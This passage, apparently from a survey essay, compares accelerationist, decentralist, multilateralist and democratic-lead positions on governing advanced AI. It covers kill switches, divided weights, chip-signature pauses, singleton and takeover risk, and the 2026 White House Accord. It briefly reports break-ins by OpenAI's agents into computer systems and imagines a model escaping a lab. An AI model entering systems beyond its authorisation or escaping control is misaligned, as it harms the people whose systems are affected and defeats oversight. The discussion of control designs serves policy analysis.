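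2. Living things are very good at this, and intelligence makes them better at finding resources.
3. States and companies are larger organisms made of many people. Capitalism moves resources towards the most useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Land had made a similar claim in his earlier work on accelerationism.
4. People should speed the process up, following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that use ever more energy.

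Accelerationists see growth as good in itself, whether or not it makes people better off. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and expect intelligence to move into machines to spread to the stars.

The accelerationists' case against central control, which has little to do with physics, is that planners work from simple models of a society too complex to predict. Planners also lose information as it travels up a hierarchy, and if the people at the top become corrupt, nothing below them can make up for it. Accelerationists further argue that planners suppress the variety a society needs to adapt, because uniform societies are easier to control. The argument resembles Bostrom's warning that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it.

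However, trial and error only works if people survive the errors. A market can replace a company that builds a bad product, but if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

The first weakness in the thermodynamic argument is in the physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* derives dissipative adaptation from a family of results that includes Crooks's theorem. For a small system exchanging heat with its surroundings, the theorem gives

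probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(S/k),

where S is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This explains why eggs break and do not reassemble, but it compares a process only with itself run backwards. To compare two different futures, a physicist also needs to know how easily the system can reach each one. England's work suggests that some systems driven by outside energy adapt to absorb more of it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, examines the much larger claim that e/acc draws from this, that physics favours ever more intelligent life and ever more productive countries and markets.

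Even if that claim were true, it would only describe what tends to happen. To conclude that people ought to help, one must also assume that whatever the universe tends towards is good, and no physical result could establish that. A reader replying to the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her body will return nutrients to the ecosystem. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that would not justify letting the patient die.

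In a more modest version of the argument, societies that refuse to adapt tend to lose out to those that adapt, so anyone who wants their society to survive should adapt. This is reasonable advice for people with that goal, but a movement with no allegiance to biology cannot promise that the survivors will be human.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that evolution would favour conscious minds over "zombie" intelligence with no inner life. Bostrom had feared the opposite, and neither side has much evidence. A commenter defending the movement in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that Beff Jezos expects no massacre, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That may be a decent value, but it does not come from thermodynamics. The same commenter thinks the real dispute is whether markets will make AI behave well.

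Markets may not keep power divided either. The *Notes* cite Fisher's theorem of natural selection, in which average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose two AI companies begin with equal sales, and each year one stays the same size while the other triples. Average growth, weighted by market share, rises as the theorem predicts, but the faster company has 75% of the market after one year and 90% after two. The variance in growth falls from 1 to 0.36 over the same period, so competition reduces the variety it depends on. New competitors must keep arriving to restore that variety, and a dominant company has a strong incentive to keep them out.

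### Andreessen's two kinds of competition

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave accelerationism money and political connections. His *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, argued that big AI companies should build as fast as they can, but without government protection against competition from start-ups and open-source developers. He called China's winning global AI dominance the greatest risk of all. His strategy, which he summarized as "We win, they lose," was for American companies, scientists and government to work together to prevent it.

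Andreessen's two aims would together spread AI power among many companies but concentrate it in one country. They are compatible if free competition is also the quickest way to beat China. If a merged national project would be quicker, or if publishing models helps Chinese developers catch up, he would have to choose between them.

The China argument was also useful in Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported that the mood changed once Andreessen brought China up. A politician who cares little about start-ups may still oppose a rule that could give China the lead. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so lighter rules would benefit it too.

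Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October. It named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints" and treated any slowing of AI as a cause of preventable deaths. It also called a technologically strong America a force for good. Andreessen denied that his philosophy was political, but Meyer (2023) disputed this in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The denial is hard to accept, since someone who thinks American power does good will want to use the state in ways that would be suspect by the standards of the 2022 *Notes*.

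### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm, but thought AI was different enough to need special care. He also rejected safety plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power" (quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained). In his informal Twitter polls, most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let any single group monopolise it, though his followers are not a representative sample.

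Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, the last meaning that some technologies are sped up more than others. He wants to favour those that make people safer without putting anyone in charge of them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and cryptography that protects privacy. If small groups can defend themselves, they need a powerful protector less.

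Faster defence helps a second AI survive in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, but speed alone may not be enough. If the second AI is 90 days behind and an attack takes ten days to prepare, the attack succeeds even if the second AI could build its defences instantly. The defences would therefore have to exist before the takeoff begins, but markets tend to underfund protection that benefits everyone. Buterin treats funding such public goods as a central problem for d/acc.

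In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) said more about what to do if defence comes too slowly. His first choice is legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proves too weak, he would accept a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. With a 99% cut, the world could do about as much computing in a year as it otherwise does in four days.

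The pause would be built into industrial AI hardware, which would stop running unless several international bodies supplied fresh digital signatures every week. The same signatures would authorise every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and spare another's. This would prevent favouritism, but the bodies could still abuse their power to stop every machine at once. Buterin accepts that risk only in an emergency, whereas the *Notes* reject any brake.

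### Dominance as government policy

The other strand entered government in January 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI and appointed David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. It proposed removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction and exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies.

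The plan also encouraged open-weight models, partly because they could become the standard for business and research around the world. Ball, its lead writer, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had entered the field to defend open source because he feared the power of AI companies. An OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", he said, comparing it to the family-owned conglomerates that dominate South Korea's economy. In public he had usually argued that open models help innovation, because he thought his audience would find that more persuasive. Support for open models could therefore appeal both to people who wanted American dominance and to people who feared corporate monopoly.

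At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promised other countries "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In practice, this meant that countries would control their own data while using American technology. Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the government presented this technology as the global gold standard. A country that runs its public services on American chips may control its data but still depend on Washington for replacements.

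The Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips. Yet that summer the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had blocked in April. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. Sacks defended selling to China, arguing that Chinese developers would keep building on American technology and that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would lose customers.

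Others who want American dominance would withhold the chips because Chinese labs are short of them. In May 2025, the United States had 75% of AI computing performance and China had 15%. Exports that shifted five percentage points from the United States to China would cut the American lead from 5:1 to 3.5:1. Sacks's policy makes sense if the sales set back Chinese chipmakers more than they help Chinese AI developers, a factual question on which people who share his goal disagree.

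**State laws.** In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI regulation for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Sacks argued that companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules, and that start-ups would suffer most.

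Federal override of state AI laws is an awkward cause for followers of the 2022 *Notes*, which praise an "archipelago" of small jurisdictions competing for members and capital. Fifty states trying different AI laws resemble this archipelago. A uniform national rule may be less burdensome, but if Congress gets it wrong, no state will have a better one. Ball's views on state laws depended on their content. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after seeing what newer models could do. He thinks transparency requirements would help in almost any future, while heavier rules could commit society to the wrong solution.

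### The Accord of September 2026

The administration also drew closer to the labs. In May 2026 it agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An executive order in June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept the framework confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it, objecting in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to a secret process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

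On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their models, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The signatories acknowledged in the text that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

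Earlier that day, Trump had said he would never stifle the technology's growth. He said there was no second place in the contest with China, and that he had not wanted to cooperate much because America was leading. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the Accord to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

The White House formed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee all this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of his deputies is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen's firm. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

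| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The controls followed several break-ins by OpenAI's agents during the year.

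A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. An auditor could find a serious failure and the public might never hear of it. The Accord does give the government regular contact with all the leading American labs. The government has enough leverage over the labs that they may have little choice about complying, but it can also use that leverage for purposes other than safety.

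### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks had left as AI czar by September 2026, but he still co-chaired the president's science and technology council. When Amodei called for a slowdown that month, Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

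Amodei published a fuller plan on 30 November that included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs and government power to block training or release. Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to keep out competitors. He argued that these requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they would be too high for the many small custom models businesses are creating (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

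If an audit cost $10 million per model, a lab with one model and $50 billion in revenue would barely notice. A company with $100 million in revenue from fifty customised models would owe $500 million, five times its revenue.

But this calculation assumes the law would cover the small company. Amodei aimed his proposals at frontier labs, and Congress could exempt everyone else. Ball has suggested applying rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on research and development, which would spare most small developers however many models they made. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially downloadable ones. Exempting them would meet Sacks's objection but leave that risk in place.

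Sacks may be right that Anthropic would benefit from rules its competitors find expensive, but that does not show that the rules are unnecessary or that Amodei's motive is commercial advantage. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by six weeks, which does not burden start-ups.

Under liability law, a court can make a company pay for a hacked hospital, but the company cannot fully compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Buterin proposes an emergency brake as a backup for such cases. Sacks proposed nothing comparable in his answer to Amodei.

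### Where the two strands part

Accelerationists who put national dominance first disagree about which chips to sell abroad, but they agree that Washington should decide. Decentralists have more reason to distrust export controls altogether, because a government that can track chips abroad could also track them at home. Buterin's soft pause would also need some control over chips, so he wants several bodies to share the power to sign authorizations, and every decision to apply to everyone.

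Decentralists also have reason to fear partnerships between the government and the labs, because these combine government and corporate power, the two kinds they most want to keep apart. Accelerationists who favor national dominance see the same partnerships as the way to turn a commercial lead into a military one. Individuals do not always fit this division. Ball fears corporate power, but he told Wiblin that frontier companies and the military were not working together closely enough.

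In the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the issue of surveillance exposed the disagreement among accelerationists. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed that an administration committed to deregulation had readily taken a regulatory approach to a company that refused to remove its protections. The 2022 *Notes* use a Chinese-style "panopticon" as their example of central control, and Buterin wants technology that makes mass surveillance harder. Sacks has warned of "Orwellian AI", meaning systems that distort the truth for political ends, but this warning does not address how much the state may learn about people.

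Both groups of accelerationists oppose requiring developers to get a licence before they train or release a model. Decentralists object that licences protect monopolies, while those who favour American dominance object mainly that licences slow American companies down. The two groups may therefore disagree when the government asks for early access to a model without formally requiring permission. Early access barely delays the labs, so it need not bother people who care mainly about speed, but decentralists have reason to object because it gives the state privileged knowledge of the most capable systems.

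Both strands still oppose approval regimes, most international regulation and heavy rules for start-ups. They also both support open-weight models, but this agreement may not last. If open American models began to help China more than they spread American technology, people who want national dominance would have a reason to restrict them, while people who fear monopoly would still want them published.

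## Multilateralists and proposals for international control, from 2023

Multilateralists want several governments to control advanced AI together, or at least to hold every developer to the same rules. Bostrom was writing about global coordination in 2005, but governments took little interest until ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

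Proposals for international control differ a great deal in how many AI powers they would leave, though accelerationists tend to treat them as a single idea. Most borrow from one of three existing bodies, one of which carries out inspections, one does research and one runs a business.

### Three models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites run by others. An AI inspectorate would likewise let companies and states build their own models under common rules, so the world could have as many developers as before. Altman and two colleagues endorsed a similar body in May 2023, and MIRI's later draft treaty combines inspection with a ban.

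Almost every country would have to join, because developers restricted elsewhere could move to one that stayed out. Inspectors might count AI chips, audit large training runs and check safety tests. They would depend on governments for enforcement, as the IAEA does when it reports a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. The main danger is that a state leaves or cheats once it gets close to a decisive capability. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. People also disagree about whether inspectors could detect secret training.

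CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded near Geneva in 1954, pools money and researchers. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. A joint AI laboratory of this kind would control its own staff and machines but nobody else's. CERN, for example, has never stopped another country from building an accelerator. The laboratory's only real penalty would be to exclude a member from the work. A "CERN for AI" would be the only developer if governments also banned rivals. Otherwise it would be one more developer in the race, and a committee of governments might well fall behind.

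Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that an AI race can end in four ways: the racers stop, one of them wins and stops the rest, they destroy one another's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Multilateralists want the first outcome, but the essay also says that no existing institution could host AGI development "without inviting immediate attack", because outsiders would fear the AI whether or not its owners could control it. A joint laboratory would therefore need to include the states most able to attack it, or give them good reason not to attack.

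Intelsat, which began in 1964, was a jointly owned business that ran communications satellites. Countries bought shares, and their votes depended on how much they owned. The American member, Comsat, started with about 61% of the shares and managed the system. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. An AI enterprise on this model would put development under one organization jointly owned by states. It could reward members with profits and access, and refuse to deal with countries that built dangerous systems.

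The obvious risk is that the largest shareholder takes over. Intelsat's history is fairly reassuring here, since the American share of the votes fell. However, the Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second AGI project would be a bigger problem than a second satellite network, because it would restart the race that the first project was supposed to end.

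### One consortium or several laboratories

In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a very secure laboratory that governments would support jointly. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would enforce this monopoly by banning everyone else's largest training runs. Companies could still build narrower systems, and members would share the benefits of the consortium's work.

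MAGIC would combine a CERN-like laboratory with a ban on comparable work elsewhere, leaving one developer, though many states would govern it. Ending the race would give its researchers time, but a mistake in their alignment work would be hard to catch because no comparable laboratory would exist to find it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left open how to make the ban politically feasible. That is a big omission, though they were describing a goal and did not claim to know how to reach it.

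Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, preferred several laboratories. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy* the same year, he proposed that secure, decentralised laboratories study safety and defences against rogue AI under multilateral oversight. He feared an arms race and the abuse of AI by whoever controlled it. With several laboratories, one could fail or fall into the wrong hands without compromising the whole effort. The drawback is that more people would hold dangerous knowledge and thieves would have more sites to target.

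Bengio also co-wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the 2025 plan for countries outside the two leaders to build advanced AI by pooling their talent, money and computing power. If they succeeded, there would be three AI powers instead of two, counting the coalition as one. The coalition could make the world safer by brokering an agreement between the other two, but it could also intensify their race by becoming another competitor.

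### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), which includes a draft treaty. According to the series introduction, the design's central idea is to give other countries real influence over only a few decisions and let the United States run everything else. Forethought thinks this would make the project easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

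The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China could become an ordinary member but not a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse.

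Members would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Outside the project, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations only with permission and under oversight to make sure the model could not automate AI research.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

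| Decision | Approval needed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | More than half of the votes | The United States |
| Deploying a model, publishing its weights or setting the AI's basic goals | Two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | The United States, or any four founders |
| Decrypting the stored weights | Six of the nine founders | Any four founders |

The United States could settle ordinary business alone. On a major decision, its 52% and the other founders' 15% add up to 67%, just over the two thirds required. The second test, agreement among six founders, matters more than it may seem. The draft treaty attached to the proposal drops it and requires only two thirds of the votes. Yet up to 23% of the shares could be unsold or in the hands of companies that cannot vote. If those shares did not count towards the total, the American portion would be

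52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%,

and the United States could make even the major decisions without anyone's consent.

Forethought's proposal adds two safeguards to voting, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. Each founding country would keep part of the encrypted weights, so no government could unlock the stored model by itself. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. But half of the computing power would be on American soil, so the switches would have to work even with American troops in the data centres. And if any single leader could use them, a frightened or vindictive government could shut the whole project down.

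Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude other countries from all AI-related trade. This gives a state such as China something to lose by racing, but the penalty is much weaker if that state has its own chips, models and customers.

Washington would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. Forethought admits that many of these threats are far from anything governments would do today, and thinks they become plausible only if leaders believe superintelligence is close. The note's author thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity, in which case sharing the cost would be the stronger attraction.

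The author supports the plan only tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong. The author's main worries are that nobody has tried a regime like this, that a group of governments may make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and that the project would concentrate power. The author also calls the small founding group unjust to most of the world's population. Forethought published the note as unfinished work that it did not plan to continue.

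Another problem is that the plan's larger training runs would bring AGI closer. The author accepts this in exchange for a lead big enough to allow pauses at critical moments. That trade is good only if the members use the lead to pause, but a government that has just paid for the largest training run in history will be under pressure to show results.

Forethought also proposes a lighter alternative, a convention under which the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and would invite other nations to draft treaties. The plan does not require a joint company to exist beforehand, but it depends on countries negotiating in weeks what normally takes years, and Forethought is unsure that anyone could enforce it.

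### China, the UN and everyone else

China's official proposals focus more on access and standards than on who builds AGI. On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same day, called for shared infrastructure, open-source development, common technical standards, safety testing and help for developing countries, with the UN as the main forum.

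Neither proposal included inspectors who could stop a training run. If China got what it asked for, more countries would use advanced AI and help write the standards, but the United States and China would still build the best models. China also has an obvious interest in rules that favour sharing, since American export controls limit its access to chips. The plan may still be sincere, but Chinese support for "global governance" is weak evidence of support for limits on Chinese labs.

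Xi Jinping again called for shared rules and standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this had alarmed Washington into seeking talks.

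The UN has created forums to discuss AI but no body to control it. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance to bring governments together. Neither can make binding rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body had considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. It also found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance.

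Those countries want different things. Many governments in the Global South mainly want affordable models, computing power and training for their own people. They have reason to be suspicious of an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. A cap on AI training could similarly preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

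Richer middle powers are more concerned about having a say. At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, urged like-minded democracies to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies). The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more bargaining power than most because they make equipment, materials or memory chips that AI companies need. But they would have to use it together, because Washington could offer each a separate deal.

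### The employees' letter and the September summit

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories worry that recursive self-improvement could produce new models faster than people can test them, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

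The signatories asked for less than MIRI did. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, which one could support without believing it was already time to do so. Pacing would also leave all the present developers in place. Its effect on polarity would depend on the terms. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the existing order, while one that bound only the leaders would let others catch up.

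The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) noted that no formal pause had followed by mid-September. The think tank argued that important groups might not work seriously on pacing until Washington or Beijing treated it as at least possible, and it urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their coming talks. It thought those talks required mutual self-interest but not trust.

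Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that it would be the first under the Trump administration. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two leaders formally established it as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

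The agreement did not limit what either country could build. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The channel would presumably cover a model that broke out of an American lab and attacked a Chinese hospital, but it might not cover one that broke out and did no damage, even though a warning about that could be more useful. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

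In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, Washington tightened restrictions on chip sales to China. Three days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that would stifle AI.

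The Chinese version was even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reported that Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

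All this amounts to crisis management between two AI powers that intend to remain rivals, though it may still be worth having. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after earlier nuclear talks had achieved nothing of substance. But it argues that China's leaders, who have had no such scare, are unlikely to accept limits on AI development. In 2024 the two countries agreed that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this is a poor precedent for an agreement to limit AI development because it did not require either country to build less AI.

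### What China would want in return

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a Lawfare article by Salib (2026) with Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently behind the United States. It says Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and use that threat to get a deal that binds both sides, a trade the subtitle describes as "throttling for pacing".

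An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts of this argument fit together. Say that China values winning the race at 100, an equal deal at 70, permanent second place at 40 and a catastrophe at zero. It thinks a race has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that otherwise it has a 60% chance of winning. Racing is then worth

0.98 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40) ≈ 74,

so China turns down even the equal deal. If throttling would cut its chance of winning to 5%, racing is worth only

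0.98 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 40) ≈ 42.

China would now much prefer the equal deal to racing, but it would still slightly prefer racing to permanent second place. Under these assumptions, the threat can persuade China to negotiate but not to accept an unequal deal. If China's estimate of the risk of catastrophe were higher, at 30%, it would prefer the equal deal even without the threat, which is one reason for the two countries to share evidence about dangerous models.

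The argument depends on whether throttling would work and whether Beijing believes that Washington would stop once it had a deal. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators already say more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the threat gets weaker each time Washington carries it out. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts see American calls for a slowdown as another way to contain China. A slowdown offer made alongside new chip restrictions will tend to confirm that suspicion, whatever its purpose.

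There are some signs that Chinese researchers take the danger seriously. According to a column in Jewish World Review, China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety grew by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist concludes that the harder task is to persuade officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding their country back. Researchers do not set Chinese policy, so the growth in papers does not show which agreements Beijing would sign.

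### Whether global control would be a singleton

Decentralists object that a body strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project would be the single world authority they want to avoid. But a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, controls even taxation and territory. How close an international body comes to being a singleton depends on its mandate, what happens to members who leave, and who can restrain it.

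| Design | Mandate | Leaving | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Examine developers and report violations | Legally possible, though other states may respond with sanctions | Members keep their own AI, armies and courts |
| Joint laboratory without a ban | Run its own research | A member loses access to the shared work | Members' votes and outside competitors |
| MAGIC | Be the only developer of advanced AI | Of little use unless the state defies the ban | Members' votes, with no competing developer |
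| Intelsat for AGI | Build AGI and authorise other large training runs | A state that then trains its own frontier model loses AI-related trade | Founders' votes, divided weights, kill switches and a time limit |

An inspectorate is very different from a singleton. It could even preserve a multipolar world by preventing any one state from racing to a decisive advantage. Its weakness is that members can leave when the rules matter most. Making withdrawal harder would improve safety from rogue projects but would also remove a protection against abuse by the inspectors and the states behind them, so no design can fully provide both.

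The objection is much stronger against a body that builds superintelligence itself. Even if a treaty forbids the project to tax anyone or seize territory, the project's AI might enable it to do both. Forethought acknowledges that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, so its draft treaty covers only an interim period and requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But a project with a decisive advantage could ignore the deadline. The founders would need to test the kill switches and the division of the weights before AGI arrived, while they still had the power to insist on repairs.

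## Supporters of a democratic lead over China, from 2024

Like many accelerationists, supporters of a democratic lead want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. But they also think advanced AI is very dangerous, and they want the lead partly so that democracies can be careful without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him from its safety research that spring, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument that October and has repeated it since.

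The supporters' argument has five steps. First, advanced AI will determine who has military power. Second, someone will build it first, because no treaty would hold everyone back. Third, an authoritarian winner would be worse than a democratic one and much harder to remove. Fourth, democracies can stay ahead if they withhold chips from China, guard their labs and invest heavily. Fifth, a comfortable lead would give democracies time to make AI safe and let them negotiate from a position of strength.

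### What a lead is worth in war

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead would equal about 20 years of ordinary progress, close to the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. He thinks even a lead of months could be decisive, but only if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

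The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so low because its technology met an enemy that made serious mistakes, so technology may not explain the whole result. The coalition had also built its weapons before the war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a better AI model does not produce drones by itself, since people still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers. He adds that the United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles.

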